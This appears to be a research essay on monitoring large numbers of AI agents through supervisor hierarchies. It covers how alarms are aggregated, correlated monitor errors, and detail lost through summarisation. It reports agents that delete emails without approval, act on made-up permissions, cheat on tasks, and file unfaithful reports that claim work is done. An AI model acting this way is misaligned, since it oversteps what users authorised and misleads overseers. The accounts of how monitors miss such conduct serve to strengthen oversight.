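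The opposite rule is to pass an alarm upward whenever any agent below has raised one. This preserves the real alarm, but with 1,000 agents and a 1% false-alarm rate, the probability of at least one false alarm on a harmless day is 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%. The human team would have a day without an alarm about once every 63 years.

The alarm also becomes less informative at every layer. The last column gives an alarm's likelihood ratio as evidence that one of the agents covered has misused a password, assuming each monitor has a hit rate of 80%.

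| Who raises the alarm | Agents covered | Alarms on harmless days | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's monitor | 1 | 1% | 80 |
| First-layer supervisor | 20 | 18% | 4.6 |
| Second-layer supervisor | 200 | 87% | 1.1 |
| Human team's alarm light | 1,000 | 99.996% | 1.0 |

An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 80 is strong evidence about one agent, but it is worthless once the hierarchy reduces it to a single bit about 1,000 agents. The alarm still gets passed up, but without the identity of the agent it concerns, which would take only a few more tokens to include.

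### Totals, maxima and ranked lists

If monitors produce scores, supervisors can do more than take a majority vote or raise an alarm whenever any monitor does. They can pass on the average score, the highest score, or the number of scores above some level. The top supervisor can work out each of these for the whole hierarchy as accurately as if it had seen every score. It takes the largest of the groups' highest scores, adds up their counts, or combines their averages using the size of each group. Detection suffers when supervisors choose a summary that doesn't fit the problem, not because the summary passes through several layers.

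To compare them, suppose harmless scores are independent and normally distributed, and problems raise the scores of the agents involved. The table gives the probability of detecting each of three kinds of problem among 1,000 agents. Each threshold is set to cause a false alarm on at most one harmless day in 100. The shifts are in standard deviations of the harmless scores.

| Problem | Average of all scores | Highest score | Number of scores above 3 |
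|---|---|---|---|
| 1 agent, shifted by 5 | 2% | 77% | 1% |
| 20 agents, each shifted by 2.5 | 23% | 55% | 80% |
| 100 agents, each shifted by 1 | 80% | 6% | 14% |

In an average of 1,000 scores, the ordinary variation of 999 agents almost completely hides a single extreme one. The highest score reveals that agent but is little help in detecting a weak pattern across 100 agents, for which the average works better. An overseer usually doesn't know in advance which kind of problem to expect.

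*Higher Criticism for Detecting Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (Donoho and Jin, 2004) studies this difficulty when a small, unknown share of many measurements carries a signal. One example is an early bioweapon attack, when a few places report slightly more of a symptom than usual but none has an alarming number. The paper's method builds on a story the statistician John Tukey told his students, in which a young psychologist is proud that 11 of 250 tests are significant at the 5% level until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5.

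Higher criticism makes this comparison at many levels and keeps the most surprising result. Each score becomes a p-value, the probability that a harmless agent would score at least as high. For n agents, the statistic is

HC = max over α of √n × (share of p-values at or below α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

It finds the level at which the share of suspicious agents most exceeds the share expected by chance. Donoho and Jin proved that, in very large samples, it detects a signal whenever the best possible test could, and it doesn't require knowing how many agents are involved or how strong the signal is. Summing the evidence fails when fewer than about √n of the n measurements carry a moderate signal. Using the highest score works as well as the best test when fewer than about n^(1/4) do, but less well between n^(1/4) and √n. For 1,000 agents, these thresholds are about 6 and 32, which fits the middle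 row of the table.

Higher criticism suits a hierarchy because it needs only counts. Each supervisor could report how many agents exceeded each of ten suspicion thresholds, and the layer above could add up the counts for each threshold. The top layer could then use the ten totals to look for both a widespread weak pattern and a small group of more suspicious agents. Donoho and Jin warn, however, that signals close to the detection limit can require enormous samples.

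These tests also require accurate data on how harmless agents behave. One harmless agent in 100,000 reaches the threshold for the highest score in the table. A company with 1,000 agents would see one such case every 100 days, so it would need years to estimate the threshold well.

A ranked list avoids this problem. Each supervisor passes on the five highest scores it has received, with the agents' names, so the five highest of all 1,000 always reach the top of the hierarchy. If a misbehaving agent's score is shifted by 3, it has about a 10% chance of exceeding the threshold for the highest score, but about a two-thirds chance of being among the top five. Someone has to look at five records every day, even when nothing is wrong, but for a problem that only one agent's record can reveal, this seems a better use of the reviewers' time than a daily alarm that doesn't identify an agent.

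### Warnings that need several approvals

A warning that names the agent can still be lost, because a supervisor may judge it unimportant and not pass it on. If three layers each pass on 80% of the real warnings they receive, about 51% (0.8³) get through all three. If each warning is sent along two separate routes of this kind, and the supervisors on each route decide independently of those on the other, about 76% (1 − 0.49²) get through on at least one route.

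*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) analyses the same structure for investment projects, where evaluators sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, while in what the paper calls a polyarchy, any one of several decision makers can approve it. A hierarchy therefore stops more bad projects than a polyarchy but also more good ones, even if the individuals are equally skilled. An ordinary reporting line is a hierarchy for warnings, so it is good at stopping false alarms but bad at delivering real warnings.

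Suppose a monitor has flagged 16 real problems and 2,000 harmless actions, as in the earlier example, and each later reader passes on 80% of the real problems and 10% of the harmless actions.

| Arrangement | Readers | Real warnings that arrive | Harmless warnings that arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| One route with three layers | 3 | 8 of 16 | 2 of 2,000 |
| Two separate routes | 6 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 2,000 |
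| Two readers at each of three layers, either of whom can pass a warning on | 6 | 14 of 16 | 14 of 2,000 |

With the same six readers, the last arrangement delivers more real warnings than two separate routes, because at every layer a warning that one reader stops can still pass through the other. It also delivers more than three times as many false alarms. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how harmful a miss is and how many cases the top of the hierarchy can review. With these numbers, 28 warnings would arrive, half of them real, which most teams could probably accept.

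In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added the cost of evaluation and worked out how large such organisations should be. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, argues that both pure forms are usually inefficient, which favours mixtures such as the one in the last row of the table. Sah (1991) describes the Moore-Shannon theorem, according to which engineers can use redundancy to build a completely reliable system from unreliable parts. But as he points out, complete reliability takes infinitely many parts, so an organisation that has to pay its readers can't reach it.

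Depth reduces detection most when every layer can stop a warning. The economist Oliver Williamson, in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), called the corresponding problem in firms control loss. Each level of management carries out only part of what the level above intended, and the fractions multiply. If each level carried out 80%, less than 9% would remain after 11 levels. When each manager supervises a fixed number of people, a firm needs more levels as it grows, so control loss can limit its size. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* used Williamson's model to simulate hierarchies with 3 to 11 levels and examined a second, parallel hierarchy as one remedy.

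Williamson's model keeps the quality of communication fixed. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let that quality change over time and use a simulation to argue that every hierarchy may eventually lose control for good. They offer this as a plausible conjecture about human organisations.

Wider spans reduce the number of layers. With 1,000 agents, a span of 4 requires five layers of supervisors, a span of 10 requires three and a span of 32 requires two. If each layer passes on 80% of the warnings it receives, 33%, 51% and 64% of warnings would reach the top, respectively. But a supervisor with 32 direct reports has less time for each than one with 10. If this lowers the share it passes on to below about 72%, two layers deliver fewer warnings than three layers at 80%. The majority-vote results also favour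 wide spans, but they don't account for supervisors' limited time, since adding up bits takes no effort.

### When the supervisors make the same mistakes

Nearly all the calculations so far treat errors as independent. A company that uses language models as monitors and supervisors can't assume this, because the models learn from similar data and may share blind spots.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often different models give the same wrong answer. They tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even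 when they came from different companies and had different architectures. This suggests that replacing weak monitors with strong ones could make their remaining errors more alike.

These percentages don't directly give the probability that two monitors miss the same problem. If monitors can only report "problem" or "no problem", two that are wrong about the same case always agree, so the relevant figure is how often they are wrong about the same case. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. Independent errors would almost never produce such a question, although some questions may be much harder than others or have a faulty answer key.

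A hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues is closer to the case of parallel routes. Each firm ranked applicants and interviewed the top quarter, so an applicant got no interview only if every firm passed them over. If 20 firms had chosen independently at random, this would have happened to 0.3% of applicants. When the firms used rankings by language models, it happened to about 20%, even when each firm used a different model. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable, in which case the models were right to agree, but that agreement made the 20 firms far less useful than 20 independent chances to be noticed.

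Majority voting can also discard correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, and at least one model was right on 98.4%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

A small shared blind spot is enough to make the choice of arrangement matter little. If the nine sensors are each still wrong 10% of the time, but in 2% of cases they are all wrong together and their other errors remain independent, the flat majority is wrong 2.03% of the time and the tree 2.10%. Without the blind spot, the tree was wrong more than twice as often as the flat majority (0.23% against 0.09%). With it, nearly all the error comes from the shared 2%, and adding sensors or removing layers would not eliminate that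 error.

Parallel routes lose much of their advantage in the same way. The two three-layer routes together deliver 76% of warnings if their outcomes are independent, but only 64% if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5. With perfect correlation they deliver 51%, the same as one route alone.

A supervisor from the same model family as the agents below it may also be worse at catching their errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it made the same mistake. The effect was strongest for models from the same company or family. Kim and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and did not measure how often monitors overlook the same misconduct in an agent's log, so the size of the effect in oversight is unknown.

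Using different models on the routes, or putting a person on one of them, would probably make the routes' decisions less alike. But if the agent leaves a login out of its report, a second route won't make up for the omission unless someone on that route reads the record.

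## What is lost when summaries are written from summaries

In the company with 1,000 agents, an account is shortened three times before it reaches the human team. The agent shortens its own record, then two layers of supervisors shorten the reports they receive without seeing that record.

Someone who summarizes a summary, rather than the original record, can choose only from what the first writer kept. A writer who copies the relevant sentence loses nothing, but if an earlier writer dropped that sentence, no later writer who sees only the summary can restore it. This follows from the data processing inequality.

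A single agent can do the same thing to its own history. When its context window fills up, its software usually has the model summarize the work so far, deletes the history and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. As *CliffCompaction* (2026) points out, each later compaction summarizes the previous summary along with the new work. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) notes that, like the writer of a daily report, the agent has to write its summary before it knows what anyone will ask. An agent that has worked for several days may have compressed its early work many times before it writes its first report.

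According to *Facts as First Class Objects* (Zahn and Chana, 2026), the first details summaries lose are exact values, edge cases and exceptions to general rules. One unauthorised login among 200 routine actions is such an exception.

How many times a detail is rewritten depends on how the summaries are combined. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmentation as Synthesis* (2026) compares merging passages one after another into a running summary with merging them in pairs, layer by layer. With 1,000 passages, a running summary could rewrite the first passage 999 times, while merging in pairs takes ten layers. If each rewriting kept a detail 99% of the time, the detail would have about a 90% chance of surviving ten rewritings and almost none of surviving 999. In this respect a hierarchy is better than a running summary. Another option is to add new conclusions to a list without rewriting the old ones.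 *ConCise* (2026) argues that this keeps early conclusions from decaying, though the list gets longer with every round.

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) reports a small test of repeated summarising. A model with 1.5 billion parameters read a long document in pieces and had to remember twelve facts spread through it. When it periodically overwrote its memory with a new summary, it recalled between 33% and 56% of the facts, doing worst when it summarised most often. When it kept all the pieces and looked up the relevant one for each question, it recalled about 95%. Most of that gap may come from the first summary rather than the later ones, because looking up the original text avoids both.

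### Instructions that disappear

Compaction can delete the rules an agent is supposed to follow. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. After 100,000 tokens the software compacted the context, and a scripted message such as "continue" prompted the agent to go on. The agent deleted no emails before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30. In 28 of those 30, the summary had omitted the instruction to wait. When the user repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, so the missing instruction explains much of the problem but not all of it.

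Wang and colleagues then placed 15 different constraints in long conversations and agent logs and tested several methods of compaction. The shortened versions kept 17% of the constraints on average, but the rate depended heavily on the material. It reached about 90% for some agent logs of only 10,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4-mini alone kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%. A separate small model, which read only the user's messages and kept a list of constraints, preserved more than 90% of them.

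These tests covered one compaction at a time, but *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) followed coding agents through many. The agents had to rebuild an existing program under three rules, which forbade copying the original, deriving their version from it, and using the internet. Although the prompt explicitly asked the model to keep constraints, the first summary left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Claude Opus 4.6 left out 0.51 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex 2.73. If the models that left out more rules also compacted more often, they would account for more of the late summaries, which could explain part of the rise in omissions.

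The losses were much smaller in real coding sessions with human users, where Salle and colleagues found that the next summary kept 81% of 269 constraints. It lost 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. They suspect that a model writes down what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a record of what it must not do. To check whether an agent stayed within its assignment, an overseer needs the instructions that were lost most often.

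Such a loss may not show in the agents' results. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, task scores barely changed when the software compacted more often, because the agents could reread their own files to check their progress. The lost rules also did not explain when agents began to cheat, since the cheating started before the first compaction.

### An experiment with hidden rules

Psychologists have long passed stories and other material along chains of people to see what survives. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) begins its account of this work with Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932) and describes a later theory that such chains drift towards what the participants already expect. In 2024, Perez and colleagues had language models retell texts along similar chains. A 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues had a more hopeful result. Chains of eight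 people who left each other messages about unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts.

Liu adapted the video game experiment for language models. The study is a single recent preprint whose code is not public, but it separates causes that other experiments mix together.

Liu built 56 worlds, which are small text-based games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it, but only if the dials match the lamps and the player has made one further move first. The player is told none of this. Each attempt, or life, earns up to five marks, the last one for reaching the goal. The starting situation changes from life to life, so a player can't succeed by repeating an earlier player's moves and has to learn the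 rules.

The rules of each world consist of five to eight facts, all of which the designer's note states in at most 300 characters. Each of the six models averaged at least 4.6 marks with that note and at most 2.2 with no information. A low score therefore mostly reflects missing knowledge, and 300 characters are enough to supply it.

In one condition, a single agent played eight lives and kept its whole history. In another, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. All six models did worse in the chain than as a single agent. Liu measured this loss as a share of the single agent's gain over an agent with no information, and it ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it only matched the single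 agent's second or third life, approximately.

### Separating one compression from many

The chain differs from the single agent in three ways. A new agent takes over for each life, it receives only a 300-character note, and the writer of that note has seen only the previous note and one life. Liu added two conditions to separate these effects. The table gives GPT-6.1 Sol's average marks in the last four lives, on the ten worlds where it lost most.

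| Condition | What the next player receives | What the writer of the note can read | Marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life | 1.65 |
| Chain with access to the record | A 300-character note | The previous note and the full record of all lives so far | 3.47 |
| Chain that passes on the record | The full record of earlier lives | No note | 4.29 |
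| Single agent | Its own history | No note | 4.24 |

The total loss is 4.24 − 1.65 = 2.59 marks, which splits into

(4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65) = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82.

The first term is the loss from changing the agent, which is practically zero. The second is the loss from compressing the record once, and the third is the loss from compressing it repeatedly. The third term makes up 70% of the total loss, and the writer could avoid it by reading the record itself, without writing a longer note.

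For GPT-6 Astra, access to the record recovered 82% of the loss. That percentage is slightly inflated because new agents with the full record scored 0.49 marks higher than the single agent, which makes the total loss smaller. Repeated compression lowered Astra's score by 1.08 marks, and a single compression lowered it by 0.72. For a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Terra, repeated compression accounted for only 40% of the loss, and a single compression lowered the score slightly more, so a weak summariser loses a lot even when it has access to the record.

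Choosing the ten worst worlds for each model may also exaggerate the effect, since a world can be among the worst partly because the chain had bad luck there. But Liu tested GPT-6.1 Sol on all 56 worlds too, and access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 marks lost (61%).

Another model graded the notes fact by fact. On 12 worlds, including the ten worst, the late notes in GPT-6.1 Sol's ordinary chain correctly stated 24% of the facts. The share rose to 47% with access to the record. For GPT-6 Astra, it rose from 40% to 54% on nine worlds.

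Telling the writer what to put in the note helped little. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 with the ordinary request, 1.98 when Liu asked it to revise the previous note, and 1.57 when it had to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Lengthening ordinary notes to 1,500 characters helped far more, raising the score to 3.83. That is slightly above the score for 300-character notes with access to the record, so a system that can't keep its records could recover much of the loss with longer summaries.

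### Patterns that no single writer can see

Liu's explanation is that a note contains what its writer has worked out, and some rules take several lives to work out. Suppose one player sees a blinking lamp, sets the dial to 3 and succeeds. The next sees a dim lamp, sets the dial to 3 and fails. Someone with both records might guess that the lamp determines the right setting. But the first player had no reason to mention the lamp and wrote only that 3 worked. The second player therefore can't compare the two lamps, and may write only that 3 doesn't always work.

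Several results fit this explanation. GPT-6.1 Sol lost only 0.03 marks in worlds that the single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 marks in worlds that it solved after the fourth life or not at all. The chain usually preserved conclusions but rarely reached new ones. Once a note stated a fact correctly, the next note did so 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note only 14% of the time. Longer notes probably helped because they had room for observations that the writer didn't yet understand.

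A supervisor faces a similar problem with the 20 agents that each copied a file to an unusual folder. Each copy means little by itself, so none of the agents has a reason to report it.

In Liu's experiment, however, each player passed information to a successor, so applying the results to reports that travel up a hierarchy is an inference. The mechanism may well carry over to oversight, but the percentages probably won't, because the two settings differ in three ways. A supervisor reads many reports side by side, which makes comparison easier than it was for Liu's players. Each player had at least one complete life to draw on, while a supervisor may see no record at all. The players were also trying to help a successor win a game, which is a different task from giving an overseer an account of their own conduct.

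Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, studied a method closer to a hierarchy, which summarises sections of a long document separately and then merges the summaries layer by layer. They warn that repeated merging can amplify claims the model has made up. With Llama 3.1 models on legal and narrative texts, reintroducing source passages gave consistently better summaries than merging alone. This agrees with Liu's advice to give the record to whoever writes the next summary, although neither study tested this on reports about agents' conduct.

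### Permissions and requirements that nobody set

A made-up claim can be especially harmful when it concerns what an agent is allowed to do. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested this with small open models on synthetic office tasks, such as merging customer records or publishing a report. For each task, a ledger listed which actions were allowed, forbidden or subject to approval. During the task, the software prompted the agent for a summary, deleted the history and had a successor agent continue. The successor didn't see the user's original request, so it depended on the summary more than most real agents would.

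Of the 1,044 summaries by Qwen3-8B and 1,094 by gpt-oss-20b, 1.2% and 2.4% respectively contained a requirement or prohibition that the record didn't support. Unsupported permissions were rarer, appearing in 1 summary by Qwen3-8B (0.1%) and 14 by gpt-oss-20b (1.3%). The true rates may be higher, because a case counted only if a simple program flagged the summary and two AI readers then confirmed it. Chu checked 60 items from an earlier set, agreed with the AI readers on 78% of them, and found more unsupported statements than they did.

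In one case, a person named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and later withdrew the approval. The summary mentioned the approval and a condition about a maintenance window, but not the withdrawal. The successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false statement with meaningless filler, the successor never renamed the folder.

Successors took unauthorised actions in 24 of 120 runs across 30 summaries with false permissions. The number fell to 7 when filler replaced the false statements, and to zero when successors had the full history. Chu combined these results after seeing them, and in a later set the filler reduced unauthorised actions only from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. The evidence that invented requirements change behaviour is weaker. In a test planned in advance, successors asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 with the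 filler, but the difference was not significant. The effect was larger in a follow-up, but it depended on a few tasks.

Chu also cites reports by OpenAI on summaries its models wrote during training. OpenAI flagged instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's. In a separate case, a successor followed restrictions that its predecessor had made up.

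A summary that wrongly reports permission can mislead a supervisor as well as a successor. A supervisor who reads that Mehta approved the change has little reason to check the record, because an approved change looks harmless. Chu didn't test how supervisors respond to such summaries.

Better instructions helped here, although they had done little for Liu's players. Chu replaced a vague sentence in the agents' instructions, "Some actions need approval," with one saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request needed approval. The share of summaries with unsupported requirements fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the tasks used to develop the study, and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones. Many of the invented requirements had begun as guesses about the vague sentence, whereas Liu's players lacked observations, which no instruction could supply. The new wording works only where the rules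 or the request name every action that needs approval. Elsewhere it could discourage agents from asking for approval when they should.

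## How senior agents use the reports they receive

Even if an agent's report mentions the borrowed password and every later summary keeps that detail, the supervisor who reads it can still mishandle it. To use reports well, a supervisor has to weigh conflicting ones, verify claims against the record where it can, and relay what it has learned along with any limits of the evidence. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* tests these three duties separately.

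### A test with prepared reports

A supervisor's final answer doesn't reliably show whether it did its job, because a chair who weighs arguments can reach the same decision as one who counts votes. The researchers who built RI-Bench, short for role integrity, therefore wrote the subordinates' material in advance and changed parts of it while keeping the case the same. They built the test from the public records of three institutions.

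In the peer-review setting, an area chair reads a paper submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, along with four reviews and the authors' reply. The area chair recommends accepting or rejecting the paper, and a program chair makes the final decision. In the court setting, a judge reads the facts of a real US Supreme Court case and excerpts from both sides' arguments, then rules on the case. In the parliamentary setting, the chair of a UK select committee reads witnesses' written evidence and writes a report.

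Eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. The model always received its role and task, and in half of the episodes it also received a list of duties, such as judging arguments by their evidence rather than by how many people made them. The table gives the average failure rate across the eight models, with the lowest and highest rates in brackets.

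| Duty | What the researchers planted | What counts as a failure | Role and task only | With duties listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify | A false procedural fact in one side's argument | The ruling repeats it as true | 3% (0–7%) | 3% (0–7%) |
| Weigh | Three vague reviews against ICLR's real decision and one specific review for it | The program chair sides with the three | 48% (20–71%) | 28% (19–36%) |
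| Relay | Two limitations on a witness's claim | The report cites the claim without either | 47% (20–65%) | 33% (20–61%) |

In the median episode the agent opened every file in its folder, so unread material probably explains few of these failures. Prepared reports allow a clean comparison but leave out much of a supervisor's work, since the chairs and judges could not question a subordinate or send anything back. None of the material concerned the conduct of AI agents, so applying the results to safety reports is an inference.

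### Checking a claim against the record

The judges did best. In each of 120 cases, the researchers misstated one procedural fact in one side's argument, usually what the lower court had decided, and left the case record correct. The judges stated the false version as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The true rate may be lower, because another model labelled the rulings, and when three human annotators checked 15 that it had labelled as repeating the error, a majority agreed with only 5 of the labels.

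But a low rate doesn't prove that the judges checked anything. Supreme Court cases are well documented, so a model may have learned the lower court's decision in training, which isn't possible with another agent's recent actions.

Most rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning that a lawyer had got it wrong. Judges pointed out the error in 9% of rulings with the basic instructions and 25% with the list of duties. Silent correction may be good enough for a legal decision, but in oversight the people at the top would learn what had happened and miss the important fact that an agent had misreported it.

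Supervisors seem to check less reliably when the right answer isn't in their folder. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) catalogues failures in teams whose members can't see each other's data. In one case, a lead agent accepted website quotations from another agent and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites. Other lead agents stated that files were "not provided" when agents they had never contacted had them.

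A supervisor that checks a report may still check the wrong thing. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests and reported "Done," but had uploaded the code to a different branch from the one the user was waiting for. Confirming the test results would have given a supervisor good evidence that the agent had done real work, but no evidence that the task was done.

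Supervisors can also trust their subagents' reports too little. In *Lost in Delegation*, a lead agent rejected a subagent's correct finding that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, because it believed the year was 2022. Lead agents discounted research in this way more often when it came from a subagent than when they had done it themselves, even though their instructions described the subagent as a specialist in factual questions.

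Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) measured how well an agent learns whom to trust. The agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a set rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted the honest scouts' reports. As the lies became more frequent, accuracy in choosing routes stayed near 85% for Claude Mythos 5 but fell to 62% for Anthropic's Sonnet models.

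### Three vague reviews against one specific review

A majority vote among monitors automatically discards an alarm raised by only one of them. A language model that reads the full reports does not need to count votes, and the peer-review setting tests whether it counts them anyway.

The researchers used 118 papers, 58 of which ICLR had accepted. Each paper came with a mix of specific reviews, which discussed its content, and vague reviews, which stayed close to a template. In the control version, three specific reviews supported ICLR's real decision and one vague review opposed it. In the adversarial version, three vague reviews opposed the decision and one specific review supported it. The eight models acting as program chairs sided with the vague majority in 457 of 944 adversarial decisions. Claude Opus 5 did so for 20% of papers and GLM-5.3 for 71%. GLM-5.3 ranked third of the eight on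 a general capability index, so general capability is not a reliable guide to how well a model weighs reports.

Following a majority is not in itself a failure, because agreement among three reviewers is some evidence for their conclusion, even if they argue for it badly, and ICLR's decision could itself be mistaken. A chair might also have reached the majority's conclusion from the paper alone. To measure how often this would happen, the researchers gave the models the papers without reviews. The models disagreed with ICLR's decision 31% of the time, so a chair who ignored the reviews would still have seemed to follow the majority in 31% of cases. The reviews account for the other 17 percentage points. Opus 5 disagreed with ICLR equally often with and without the reviews, while GLM-5.3 disagreed 47 percentage points more often with them.

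Some of those 17 points may reflect good judgement. In a pilot check of four papers, two annotators found the specific reviewer's individual claims accurate more often than a vague reviewer's. Yet one annotator judged the majority's side better grounded on all four papers, and the other on three. Four papers are too few to establish whether chairs who followed the majority were usually wrong.

The adversarial version changed the scores, the direction of the arguments and their level of detail together, so the researchers also varied each separately. When they removed every numerical score, chairs followed the majority only 3 points less often, which means the chairs were responding to the text. When two specific reviews opposed ICLR's decision and two vague ones supported it, chairs sided with the specific pair 51% of the time, whereas they reached the same verdict 31% of the time when they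 saw only the paper. The models evidently gave weight to specific arguments, but a larger number of vague ones could outweigh them. In tests on 30 papers with four models, chairs followed the vague reviews in 28% of decisions when these outnumbered specific ones two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

A supervisor of 20 agents could receive 19 uneventful reports and one about a password. No RI-Bench experiment had a split that lopsided. Reviewers of one paper are also judging the same thing when they disagree, whereas the 19 uneventful reports are about different agents from the one in the password report. RI-Bench doesn't test whether language models recognize this difference.

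### Findings that lose their limits

For the parliamentary setting, the researchers took one factual claim from each of two witnesses in 120 inquiries. They rewrote each claim to include two limitations, such as a small sample and a restriction to one region. With the basic instructions, the committee chairs cited 877 of the 1,920 claims and dropped both limitations from 410 of them. Opus 5 had the lowest rate, dropping both from 20% of the claims it cited, and GLM-5.3-Flash had the highest, at 65%.

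Only 467 claims, about a quarter of the total, reached the report with at least one of their two limitations, which is a lenient measure of success. Citing a claim without its limitations makes the evidence look stronger than it was, whereas leaving the claim out may be reasonable, because a report can't include everything.

The absolute rates are uncertain. When three people labelled the same sample, one found that 14% of cited claims had lost both limitations and another found 85%. Taking the majority label for each claim gave 47%, the same rate as the model that did the labelling. The figures are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many limitations a real supervisor would drop.

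Leaving out a claim's limitation can do more harm than leaving out the whole claim. Suppose a monitor reports that it found no unauthorised logins in the half of the logs it could read. If the supervisor shortens this to "no unauthorised logins", the overseer is reassured about logs the monitor couldn't read. An overseer who had heard nothing about logins would have had a reason to ask.

### What listing the duties changes

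One duty on the list was for program chairs to override a recommendation that merely tallied votes. With the list, majority following fell from 48% to 28%. Models that had the same list but saw only the paper disagreed with ICLR slightly more often, at 34%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B improved most, from 66% to 27%, followed by GLM-5.3, from 71% to 33%. Opus 5 had little room to improve and barely changed.

The chairs also agreed less often with good reviews. In the control version, where three specific reviews supported ICLR's decision, the share of chairs that agreed with the reviews fell from 99% to 91%. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it fell from 97% to 83%. Part of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving less weight to all reviews. If a company gave its supervisors such a list, they might dismiss more warnings from subordinates, including well-supported ones.

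The committee chairs cited more claims when they had the list (55% compared with 46%) and dropped fewer limitations. The loss rate also fell from 46% to 33% among the 723 claims that they cited under both sets of instructions, so a different choice of claims doesn't fully explain the improvement. With the list, the chairs restored the limitations of 139 of these claims but dropped those of another 51. The overall loss rate for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had shown the largest drop in following the majority, stayed at about 60%.

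### A second layer that agrees with the first

The program chair could have corrected the area chair, because it read the same paper, reviews and reply before deciding. But in the adversarial version with basic instructions, its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 episodes. When explicitly told to decide independently, it still agreed in 891 of 939 episodes. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, accounted for 28 of the 48 disagreements.

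So adding a layer of supervision doesn't necessarily add a check. The program chair may have deferred to the recommendation, but both chairs ran on the same model and read the same documents, so they might have agreed even if the program chair had never seen it. Testing a program chair who hadn't seen the recommendation would have separated these explanations, but RI-Bench didn't do this. In either case, a company that treats two approvals as independent judgements will overestimate its protection.

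In the earlier calculations, each layer passed on 80% of real warnings, and the losses compounded. A supervisor that agrees with the layer below 99% of the time would lose far fewer of the warnings it receives, but it would also almost never restore one that the layer below had dismissed. Peer review was the only setting with two tiers, and the chairs could not discuss the case, so it is unclear whether longer chains, or supervisors who can ask questions, behave the same way.

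### Facts that only one agent has

Sometimes only one member of a group knows the decisive fact, and the group never discusses it. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone has favour a wrong answer and members can find the right one only by combining what each of them alone knows. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that human groups in these tasks talked far more about shared facts than about facts only one member had, and were less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts.

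*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that West City has hotels ready, that East Town has shelter and volunteers, and that North Hill has only a school without privacy. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has stopped the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so North Hill is the right choice.

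Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Discussion helped less in larger groups. For GPT-4.1, it raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven.
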